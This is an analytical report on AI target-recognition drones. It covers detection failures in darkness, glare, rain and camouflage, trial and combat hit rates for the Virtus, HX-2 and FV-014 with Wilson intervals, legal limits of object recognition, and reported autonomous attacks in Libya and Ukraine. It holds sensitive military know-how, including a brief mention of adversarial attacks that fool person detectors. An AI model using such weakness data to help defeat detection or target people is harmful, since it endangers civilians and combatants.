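Infrared cameras, which show heat and so work at night, have the same problem. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on three sets of infrared drone images. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that also produced much of the STORE study. The detector scored 63.3 on the stricter measure when tested on new images from the same three sets. It scored 50.8 on a fourth set that looked similar, and only 25.6 on a fifth, taken from heights of 5 to 20 metres instead of mostly 40 to 120. Adding real infrared images from the two new sets to the training data raised the scores on those sets to 67.5 and 52.3.

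The detector could therefore handle these scenes reasonably well once it had trained on similar ones. A strike drone passes through all of these heights in a single dive, so its makers need training images from each. Artificial images can replace some of the real ones. Eker and colleagues used generative AI to turn colour photographs of the new settings into imitation infrared, and combined them with plain greyscale copies. This closed 60–70% of the gap, but it still required photographs from the new settings, which an army may not have if it is preparing for a war in a region where it cannot fly.

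### Darkness, glare and rain

In *AegisBench*, a preprint on software that searches for missing people from drones, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors under nine simulated conditions. They are at a high school, and their paper alone is not enough to justify a purchase. But the design is sensible, and they released the code and the results for every condition. They chose each detector's threshold on clear images and then kept it fixed, much as a crew would have to in flight.

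In clear light, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. In the dimmest simulated images, which correspond to late dusk rather than full darkness, none of the three found anyone. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the scores across all thresholds were also close to zero. One of the detectors was also tested on 300 real night pictures and found 2 of the 759 people in them. Those pictures were taken in cities and differed from the training images in more than lighting, so darkness probably explains only part of the failure. Extra training on dim images raised the share of people found in the simulated dusk to between 6% and 19%, but the detector still found only 4 people in the real night pictures.

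Glare instead caused false alarms, which rose from 33 to 655 for one detector on one set of images, while its precision fell from 97% to 51%. Simulated rain made little difference on one set but wiped out nearly all detections on the other. The rain streaks were much longer relative to the people in the second set, which may explain the difference, but the authors did not run the test that would confirm it. A claim that a drone's software "works in rain" is hard to interpret without knowing how large the targets were in the images.

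*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on driverless cars, also suggests that missed objects are the main danger when developers set a threshold in familiar conditions and use it in new ones. There is little comparable military evidence. For *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026), Shuvo, Panth and colleagues had to create artificial night, thermal and obscured versions of a military drone dataset because the original did not cover such conditions.

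Missed objects are a particular problem for human control. An operator can see a false alarm on the screen and reject it, but a miss leaves no mark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an empty scene looks the same as one in which the software has failed to detect the people present. Missing a tank loses the army a target, but if the software misses three people beside the tank, an operator who relies on the rectangles may approve the strike in the belief that nobody is near. A thermal camera would help at night only if its software had been trained on suitable images.

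### Camouflage, decoys and deception

Armies also camouflage their vehicles to avoid recognition. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, another TNO team (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. It scored 86.6 on the stricter measure for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered the score most, followed by netting. Multi-spectral covers lowered it less, perhaps because they leave the vehicle's outline largely intact. When the team added artificially camouflaged vehicles to the training pictures, the score for camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9.

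Most of these pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were usually easy to see. The software had difficulty telling one type from another, which is serious because the types included both the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses. In images taken from the air, where a vehicle covers fewer pixels, the software would also have to detect the vehicle first, so the loss could well be larger.

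A decoy causes a false alarm rather than a missed target. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) notes that armies have long built dummy tanks and mock airbases. The TNO team tested camouflage but not decoys, so its results can't be applied to them. A more accurate model might be easier to fool with a good dummy, because the dummy has the shape that the model learned to recognise. A second type of sensor might help, as might a person who notices that the tank hasn't moved for days.

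An opponent can also exploit the software's weaknesses. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that attempts to deceive software that detects people succeeded in more than 74% of test images across different weather and landscapes. The same methods may not work against a particular drone. But an army that learns how an enemy's drones recognise targets will look for ways to exploit that knowledge, and good results from earlier tests may then no longer show how well the software performs.

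### Finding the failures before the enemy does

Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter, so a buyer's tests can easily miss one in which the software performs badly. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a third TNO study, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested an off-the-shelf classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles cut out of three public videos from Ukraine. It named the vehicle type correctly in 81% of cases in the first video, 45% in the second, which was of lower quality, and 88% in the third. An army that tested it only on the first and third videos would have thought it decent. The classifier also didn't have to find the vehicles, which is the harder half of the job, because every picture already contained one.

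The team also tried to automate the search for such weak spots. Its program groups test images by their surroundings and describes each group in words, so that engineers can see, for example, that a model fails in snow. The program did well with photographs of dogs, and it picked out the artificial snow, rain and blur the researchers had added. It mostly sorted the pictures of military vehicles by the video they came from, and its description of the poor-quality group left out the poor quality. Alblas and colleagues do not think the method can replace human inspection yet.

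None of these studies gives an error rate for the HX-2, the Virtus or the FV-014. The makers' software was probably trained on images of far more military vehicles than the STORE models were, and it can follow an object through many video frames, whereas most of the tests used single pictures. The score of 29.3 therefore does not show how accurate Helsing's software is. An advertised accuracy of 95% would warrant the same caution if the maker had chosen the test images itself, perhaps from terrain that appeared in its model's training data.

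An army could test the software on a set of images kept secret from the makers, as STORE does with its own set. It could ask for precision and recall at the threshold the drone will use, with separate figures for night, rain, camouflage and small targets. It would have to repeat the test after every software update that changes the model or the threshold.

### Object type and legal status

Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that the software recognises types of object. The benchmark in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) divides vehicles in combat videos from Telegram, X and YouTube into three classes: heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured ones, and trucks. The STORE test was even less specific, putting tanks and family cars into a single "vehicle" class to suit models trained on civilian data. Liezenga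 and colleagues accept that a person would have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat.

Whether an attacker may strike depends on the target's status, which can change while the object looks the same. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that civilians lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer is a lawful target while he fires a mortar from his pickup, but not when he delivers vegetables in it the next day. The software would label the pickup correctly on both days but would not detect the change in the farmer's status.

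Some signs of a person's legal status are visible. A crew that climbs out of a tank with raised hands has surrendered, and developers could train software to treat raised hands as a reason to hold fire. That might prevent some unlawful attacks, but it would not protect a crew that surrenders inside the tank or behind smoke. A civilian in the back of an army truck is also invisible from above. The truck may still be a lawful target, but the attacker has to take the passenger into account when judging proportionality.

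Software may struggle to recognise that a tank is already destroyed, even though the damage is visible. A drone that strikes a burnt-out hull wastes a warhead and may kill people who have come to recover the wounded. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes a disaster-response exercise in which software marked 35.3% of the road length in its aerial maps as damaged, when the researchers expected about 5%. Roads differ from tanks, but the result suggests that developers would have to train and test damage recognition separately.

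Developers have for some time wanted software that identifies more than an object's type. *HADRON* (2024), a military drone project, aimed to detect people and vehicles and also to classify them as allied, enemy or unknown. Even a reliable "enemy" label would not show whether a soldier was wounded or trying to surrender.

An accuracy score alone doesn't establish whether an attack was lawful. A correctly identified tank may stand beside a kindergarten, and an attack on a wrongly identified vehicle may be lawful if the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. Test results do, however, affect what counts as reasonable care. A commander who has read that the software detects almost nobody after dusk would have a hard time explaining why he took an empty screen at night to mean that nobody was there.

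## Hit rates in army trials and in combat

A strike can fail because of the drone's recognition software, motor or radio, the weather, or the crew. Since October 2025 several armies have flown the Virtus and the HX-2 at practice targets, and Ukrainian units have used both in combat. Most of the public results come from leaks or the makers.

### Kenya and Germany, October 2025

At Haraka Storm, a yearly British Army exercise in Kenya, soldiers try out equipment that the army might buy. The October 2025 exercise took place in 35-degree heat and torrential rain. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people, reports that Stark brought four Virtus drones and launched two, and that both missed by a wide margin. The drones carried no warheads, but the crews had to fly them into the targets, which wrecks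 the drones even without an explosion. Harici, a Turkish outlet, reports that Stark was willing to crash only two of the four.

The Virtus missed twice more that month in a German trial, which DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) places near Munster, in the north of the country. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on the Financial Times and Handelsblatt, reports that a drone veered off course, caught fire and fell into a wood. A battery also caught fire in Kenya, though accounts differ on whether that happened in the air or on impact.

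Helsing's HX-2 took part in both trials. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* reports five hits in Kenya and 17 in Germany. According to leaked results in DroneXL (2025), the 17 hits in Germany came from 17 attempts. Rheinmetall's drone did not take part in the German trial.

The Kenyan result may be more interesting for a buyer, because soldiers of a British infantry battalion operated the HX-2 for 18 days without direct support from Helsing, according to Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya*. But this information comes from a Helsing employee who worked alongside the soldiers, so the company was at least close by.

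Stark replied that the trials were experimental. In Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, a spokesperson adds that the company successfully flew more than a dozen missions in Kenya. This is compatible with two misses, since a mission can succeed without a strike attempt. They also said that the system in Ukraine uses a reconnaissance drone to find the target and a separate munition to strike it, and that Stark was still adapting the British and German versions. The Spectator Australia quotes the company's blunter official response, "we have crashed a hundred times".

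That is a reasonable defence of a development programme, especially at such a young firm. Even Stark's competitors defended it to Resilience Media, though they had an interest in doing so, because one start-up's failure can make armies wary of all of them. But an army that has to choose a drone within months needs to know what caused the four misses and what Stark changed afterwards.

### General Breuer's figure, and the trials of 2026

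In December 2025 General Carsten Breuer, the highest-ranking soldier in the Bundeswehr, contradicted the reports of poor performance. According to Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, he said both drones had reached a "probability of destroying targets" of more than 90% in recent tests. No count of flights seems to be public. If the four October misses were included, the Virtus would have needed at least 37 hits and no other misses to exceed 90%. Breuer therefore probably left those misses out, or gave a combined figure for the Virtus and the more successful HX-2.

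It is also unclear what "destroying" meant. Világgazdaság's *Németország bemutatta az új szuperfegyverét* (2025) reports that the Bundeswehr had just tested drone swarms without live warheads at its Altmark training area. If the figure comes from flights like these, it is an estimate of what the hits would have done to a real target.

Stark and the warhead maker TDW fired a Virtus with a live warhead later that month. UNITED24 Media's *A Nightmare for Russian Armor* reports that, according to the companies, the warhead penetrated more than 800 millimetres of armour steel. This is good evidence about the warhead, but it has little bearing on the October misses, because a warhead matters only if the drone reaches its target.

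The German trials of early 2026 produced no public hit rates. On 18 February Rheinmetall demonstrated the FV-014 for a possible NATO customer, with simulated attack flights. The company says the operator can proceed with or abort an attack, as Taylor (2026) reports in *Loitering munition system demonstrated for potential NATO customer by Rheinmetall*. In April the Bundeswehr tested several drones together at Ohrdruf, against stationary and moving targets. It called the results positive but gave no figures in its release, reprinted in Städtische Allgemeine Zeitung's *Unbemannte Systeme der Bundeswehr*.

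In Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania, the HX-2 flew 17 sorties under jamming and scored 15 hits and two near misses, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills* (2026) gives the same numbers. It is less clear who recorded the results. razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* mentions army records of at least one launch, which doesn't establish that the army recorded all 17. Whether a near miss is a failure depends on the target, since a warhead that explodes two metres away may wreck a pickup but leave a tank able to drive.

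From 21 September to 14 October 2026, Helsing flew the HX-2 in Portugal in a European Defence Agency trial campaign. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports the company's claim of a "100% strike rate" there, including strikes on moving targets, with satellite navigation fully jammed all the way to the target. That rate means little without the number of attacks. The HX-2 should also handle this kind of jamming best, because it navigates by camera, and jamming the operator's radio link would be a different test.

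Both German drones have since passed live-warhead tests for the Bundeswehr, but the outlets disagree about the dates. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, puts both tests in November. But hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that the Virtus completed its test at the end of August and the HX-2 in the week before the article appeared on 19 November. The discrepancy probably comes from the German procurement office's release, *Loitering Munition* (2026), which mentions only tests in calendar week 46, which began on 9 November. hartpunkt's dates are more specific and fit the release if the campaign ended in week 46, so August is probably right for the Virtus.

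The drones had to hit assigned targets reliably, and the warhead had to work on arrival. Much of the testing took place at Meppen, a firing range of about 200 square kilometres, and photographs from the office show each drone just before it strikes a tank. UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* (2026) notes that the office disclosed neither the number of launches nor the success rate. The result is still a real improvement for the Virtus on October 2025. But the test covered only the end of a strike, because the testers had already chosen the target. Qualification of the complete system was still under way in November.

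### Combat in Ukraine

Helsing's first strike drone in Ukraine was the HF-1, a simpler model it developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. The original order was for 4,000. Helsing had delivered 1,950 by July 2025, and a German aid package added 600 in January 2026, according to Kutielieva and Balachuk in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the senior sergeant of a drone unit near Pokrovsk, said that the HF-1 did poorly at first and that Helsing improved it after feedback from soldiers. He told DW in *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) that the drone has hit more than 50% of its targets in that sector. He gave no numbers behind the percentage, but he uses the drone rather than sells it, and he brought up its early problems himself.

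The HX-2's early reported results were worse. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a pause in Ukrainian orders and on a presentation about the drone that German defence ministry staff had compiled on 20 November 2025. Only 25% of the HX-2s took off in front-line tests, according to BB.LV's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026), which relays the report. Espreso (2026) identifies the testers as Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a specialised drone unit. Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the launch catapult, and three said jamming near the front cut the link to the operator.

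The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that some of the drones also lacked terminal guidance, mid-flight navigation and visual target acquisition. Those drones could not carry out the attack sequence that Köhler described, so their results are poor evidence about the missing software. Brünjes's remark that Ukraine didn't want automatic target recognition might explain one of the gaps, but it wouldn't explain the missing terminal guidance, which Ukrainian FPV crews use all the time.

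Helsing rejected the report, saying it did not know of the presentation and denying that many HX-2s failed on take-off. Kyiv Post reports that a ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, which weakens its authority but does not contradict its figures. Helsing also pointed to demand, saying in Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* that more than six Ukrainian units wanted the drone and that the unit that had tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. Soldiers can want a drone that often fails if it hits targets their other weapons cannot reach, so a take-off rate from Helsing's own records would have been a more direct answer.

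Soon afterwards, the newspaper Welt reported a second figure, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. A Ukrainian document held by the German ministry recorded five hits in 14 uses of the HX-2. Politico, in an article that Europarabct reposted, cited internal ministry information that the drone reached its target a third of the time. Defence24 also reported five hits in 14 uses, citing a confidential briefing. The three reports most likely go back to the same 14 flights, so they are stronger evidence that the document exists than that its count is correct.

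Militarnyi lists unstable video, limited target acquisition and a rigid touch control among the causes, and Defence24 adds a fixed camera without zoom. Russian air defence was mostly not to blame. Operators had to fly dangerously close to identify what they saw, and lost drones doing so. These faults directly affect human control, because operators use the same picture to confirm a target. If it is so poor that a trained crew has to risk the drone to identify a vehicle, a confirmation from a safer distance may be unreliable.

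Yeni Akit's *Türkiye'den TB2 SİHA almaları gündeme gelmişti! Kendi İHA'ları resmen çuvalladı* reports that Helsing responded to the five-in-14 figure by saying that only a "low double-digit number" of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for statistics.

DW's reporter watched an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk, apparently in March 2026, though the article came out on 3 July. The crew had chosen the day for its weather. On the first attempt, the motor didn't start after trouble with the connection to the ground station. On the second, the drone took off, but the sky had clouded over, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew aborted the flight. On its next deployment, after the reporter had left, the crew hit a truck. The soldiers showed a reconnaissance drone's video of the strike and attributed the success to better weather.

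The commander, whose call sign is Black, also said that reconnaissance crews normally supply the target, but that the HX-2 can identify targets by itself and continues alone once the pilot has confirmed one. His account matches Köhler's sequence and is worth more than another company statement because he flies the drone in combat. It also suggests that at least one Ukrainian unit now uses target recognition. Black said the HX-2 is vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones, although Helsing's product page claims it is immune. He and his comrades knew of other shortcomings but did not disclose them.

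The newest figures are better. Helsing told the New York Times that about 70% of HX-2 combat missions in Ukraine succeed, as 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* (2026) reported in July. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade put the success rate at about 80% of the drones they launch, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, a summary of a film by a Ukrainian state outlet. In October an industry source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025, and that users praised the drone for reaching targets near the city of Donetsk. The source referred to "our end-users", which suggests that the source works for a supplier. The Ukrainian publication Defense Express warned that such claims are hard to check independently, as 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink чи маркетинг*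 notes.

Helsing's statements are somewhat hard to reconcile. In DW's article, the company says that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and in April it did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate. The New York Times reported the 70% hit rate on 11 July. Perhaps most of the thousands of missions took place after the spring, which is possible because Helsing was delivering several hundred drones a month. The HX-2 has likely improved since 2025, because the HF-1 also improved and early faults such as a bad catapult are the sort engineers can fix. Any estimate of the improvement's size depends on trusting the company and its customers.

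### How little 14 attacks can settle

Five hits in 14 attacks is a hit rate of 36%. One more hit would have made it 43%, and one fewer 29%. A drone with a true hit rate of 20% would get five or more hits in 14 attacks about one time in eight, and a drone with a true hit rate of 55% would get five or fewer about as often.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 cases if one calculates it the same way each time. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

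(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of attacks, p the share of hits, and z is 1.96. With n = 14 and p = 5/14 it gives 0.388 ± 0.224, or roughly 16% to 61%. The same formula can be applied to every published result that comes with a count.

| Where and when | Drone | Hits | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya and Germany, October 2025 | Virtus | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0–49% |
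| Germany, October 2025 | HX-2 | 17 of 17 | 100% | 82–100% |
| Ukraine, 2025 | HX-2 | 5 of 14 | 36% | 16–61% |
| Lithuania, 2026 | HX-2 | 15 of 17 | 88% | 66–97% |

Helsing is right that 14 attacks are too few to establish the HX-2's hit rate in combat, but the same objection applies to the results it cites. A drone that misses nearly one time in five could still have achieved the perfect score in Germany. The Virtus's four misses, which led one observer to speak of a disaster, could have come from a drone that hits almost half the time.

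If the HX-2 had been equally likely to hit its target in Ukraine and Lithuania, a gap as wide as the one between 5 of 14 and 15 of 17 would occur less than one time in a hundred. Something about the drones, the crews or the conditions was therefore probably different.

Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow. The formula assumes that each attack is independent, but one bad batch of parts or one software error can cause several flights in a row to fail. The formula also doesn't account for how results become public. Companies have little reason to publish poor results, and people who leak documents usually want to support a particular view.

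To estimate a hit rate of around 70% to within five percentage points, an army would need data from a little over 300 attacks under similar conditions. If the claim of thousands of missions is true, the records for this calculation already exist in Ukraine. There should be even more records for the American-made Hornet, since Ukrainian forces launched over 10,000 of them in the summer of 2026, according to 24 Канал.

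### Why ranges and the front give different figures

A drone's hit rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Between the first failed start and the hit on the truck, the crew that DW visited tried to launch at least three times, got two drones into the air and completed one attack. Its hit rate can therefore be given as at most 33% of launch attempts, 50% of flights or 100% of completed attacks. Published figures also use different measures. Karpyuk counts targets, the 59th Brigade counts launched drones, and Helsing's 70% refers to missions. If only a quarter of the drones take off, only a quarter of those the army bought can hit a target, even if every drone that flies does so. The leaked take-off rate and Helsing's claim of hits "very close to or of 100%" in army trials could therefore in principle both be true.

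Jamming also differs between trials and combat. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, said the HX-2 did well in Lithuania "even under jamming". But the people who jam drones in an exercise have to follow a timetable and safety rules. Russian units change their methods whenever a drone gets through, so good results against earlier jamming soon go out of date. Helsing told DW that it was still adapting the HX-2 to those changes.

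Weather probably explains part of the gap as well, though trials don't always have better conditions. The Virtus flew in extreme heat in Kenya, while the crew near Pokrovsk could choose which day to fly. A unit under attack can't wait for clouds to pass, so its hit rate would include flights that a test director would have postponed.

The version of the drone may be the largest difference. The HX-2s in the 2025 tests apparently lacked functions that other HX-2s had, and Helsing revises the software so often that a drone from November and one from the following June may have little more than the name and airframe in common. According to Yeni Akit, the company cited confidentiality in declining to comment on technical differences between the drones in Ukraine and those Germany will buy. Without the version number, a buyer can't tell whether the 36% figure applies to the drone on offer or to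 an earlier version.

Hit rates also depend on the crew, because a strike takes many small skills, such as setting up the catapult or reading a poor picture. The British soldiers in Kenya had 18 days to practise with the HX-2. The soldiers near Pokrovsk had already flown the HF-1 and had a support chat with the manufacturer, and Helsing says its own staff took part in front-line tests. Most units won't have an engineer on call, so their results could easily be worse than those in Kenya or near Pokrovsk.

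Finally, someone at the front has to find the target first, whereas testers on a range place it themselves. The target may also be a decoy, or may have moved by the time the drone arrives. The Ukrainian operators lost drones because they had to fly close to identify what they saw. This problem hardly arises in a trial where the target is known to be the only tank on the range.

### A hit on the wrong target

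A hit rate measures how often drones strike what their crews sent them against. If a crew mistakes a farmer's truck for an army truck and the drone flies into it, the strike counts as a hit. So does a strike on a burnt-out wreck, unless somebody checks the video. Black says the HX-2 still can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed. If an operator sees children beside the target and breaks off, the mission counts as one without a hit. An army that ranked its crews or suppliers by hit rate would penalise the decision that the law of armed conflict requires in that situation.

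Accuracy matters to civilians because a drone that misses its target comes down somewhere else. The Virtus that fell into a German wood had no warhead, but the same failure over a town with several kilograms of explosive on board could kill people. A commander judging whether the expected harm is proportionate needs to know how often the drone misses and by how far. The published figures for the Virtus and the HX-2 give a rough idea of how often they miss, but almost no information about how far.

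No published trial of these drones appears to test whether the software, or the operator who relies on it, can tell soldiers from civilians. The live-fire tests at Meppen could hardly have done so, because nobody can stand near a live target. But armies have flown many of their trials without warheads, and Helsing has a simulator for HX-2 operators. Testers could put civilian vans among the army trucks and record how often operators confirm the wrong vehicle, how often they reject the right one, and how long they take. They could also cut the link just before the operator confirms a target and see what the drone does next. The Virtus can fly home and land when it has no target, so testing it this way would not use up a drone on every attempt.

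## Reported attacks without a human decision

According to reports from Libya and Ukraine, drones have selected and attacked targets by themselves, in some cases without a link to an operator at any point. The evidence ranges from a computer recovered from wreckage to one manufacturer's own account.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known report comes from a United Nations panel that investigated breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. In spring 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues (2021) write in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel adds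 that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

The panel describes no particular attack, and its use of "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 hit any of the convoys. A weapon that doesn't require a link may still have one, which an operator may use to confirm the target. The HX-2 would fit the same description if jamming cut its link just after the operator had confirmed a tank as the target.

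The panel also does not write that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. It mentions "significant casualties" in a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, so the phrase probably refers to wrecked launchers and perhaps their crews. An analysis by The Verge, which the ICRC reprints in its casebook, applies the phrase to Haftar's forces in general, but rightly notes that the panel never explicitly reports deaths.

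Much of the press went further. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed* mentioned only possible attacks in its headline, but Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* included possible deaths. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) was more careful about deaths, but placed the drone's likely use in March 2020. The panel gives 27 March only as the start of the government's offensive and dates its identification of the Kargu-2 transfer to 27 May. The drones could have arrived earlier, but the panel doesn't connect one to a strike in March.

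The passage comes from a section on how foreign weapons changed the war. The panel lists its sources for that section together: confidential military contacts, reports from the UN mission, think-tank articles, social media commentary and its own analysis. It also complains that Turkey gave no detailed answers to its questions about arms deliveries. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously. But The Independent cites STM's description of a drone that uses machine learning to select and engage targets.

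The panel established that Turkey had sent Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of the embargo, but not whom they hit or whether an operator had chosen the target.

### Ukrainian drones without a link

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told New Scientist about a 2024 trial of drones in "Terminator mode". According to the account relayed in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. A later article, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

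If the account is true, these were autonomous weapons by all the usual definitions. The last human decision was to launch them into a particular area. The drones would have attacked a medic or a surrendering soldier just as they would anyone else, so the crew could comply with the rule of distinction only by making sure no such person was in the area.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one man who sells drones. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said the drones sent back no video and had no other link, and that his company had not repeated the trial. The count of two dead must therefore come from another observation. Small Wars Journal added "if true" to its account. New Scientist's headline, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reproduces, had no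 such caveat. The words "for the first time" also imply that New Scientist's editors did not regard the Libyan deaths as established.

Other Ukrainian claims concern drones that lose their control link after launch. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find* reports one such official claim. In that attack, people had chosen the kind of target before launch, and parked military aircraft are much easier to tell from civilian objects than trucks are.

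The Hornet may be the more important example because Ukraine uses it in large numbers against vehicles. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana, examines 13 strike videos, nine of them from more than 80 kilometres behind the front. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the Hornet's guidance lets it "independently select its target", even without a connection. A drone could plausibly lose its connection that far behind the front, but Barros was describing what the Hornet can do, and the videos don't establish whether a person or the drone selected the vehicles.

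### Russia's V2U

Ukraine has recovered wreckage of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, so its claims about this drone are better supported. Its military intelligence service published details in mid-2025, when the V2U was flying mainly in the Sumy region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*. The service said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) lists a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for running AI, on a Chinese circuit board, and a downward-facing laser sensor, which may help the drone match the terrain below with a map. Russia reportedly sent the drones out in groups of two to about six.

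CSIS (2026) concluded in April that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. It cites Ukrainian engineers, who found no components for operator control in the V2U drones they examined but did find enough computing power to run recognition software. It also cites observers who saw the drones fly through jammed areas, select targets and stay together using visual markings. If CSIS is right, people chose the area and the kinds of target before launch and made no decision after that. CSIS also reports civilian casualties.

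Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* includes a "radio relay" among the parts that Ukrainian intelligence had listed. If the relay carried video or commands, a person may have had some part in the attacks. But it may only have passed data between drones, or Russia may have left it out of the later V2Us that CSIS was referring to. Given this uncertainty, CSIS's "likely" seems about right.

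### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe that no pilot guided the drone.

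The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Its computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its contents. They reported finding terrain images for navigation and code for recognising certain objects, such as propane tanks. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left the software to choose the exact target there, most likely a propane tank.

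The code for recognising propane tanks is the most important part of this evidence because it suggests that the software helped choose the target. Without that code, a drone with no antenna could have been flying to stored coordinates and using its camera only to navigate. But the only public source for what the code contained is Ukrainian officials, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The paper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Even so, this case has a date, a place, named victims and physical parts, none of which the Libyan report gives for any attack by a Kargu-2.

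The software's choice of target probably did not cause the deaths. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached any tank. A drone with no recognition software could have hit the same building. People had already made the worst decision, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its test drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Requiring an operator to confirm the target would not have helped if the operator wanted to hit the tanks.

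Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. The word "documented" matters because CSIS had reported civilian casualties from the V2U three months before the attack. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) broadened the claim considerably, to "the first Russian-inflicted deaths without a human in the loop". Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

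### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Machine errors can also kill when a person approves the attack. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down two allied jets. On 22 March one destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the three men. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system targeted the aircraft.

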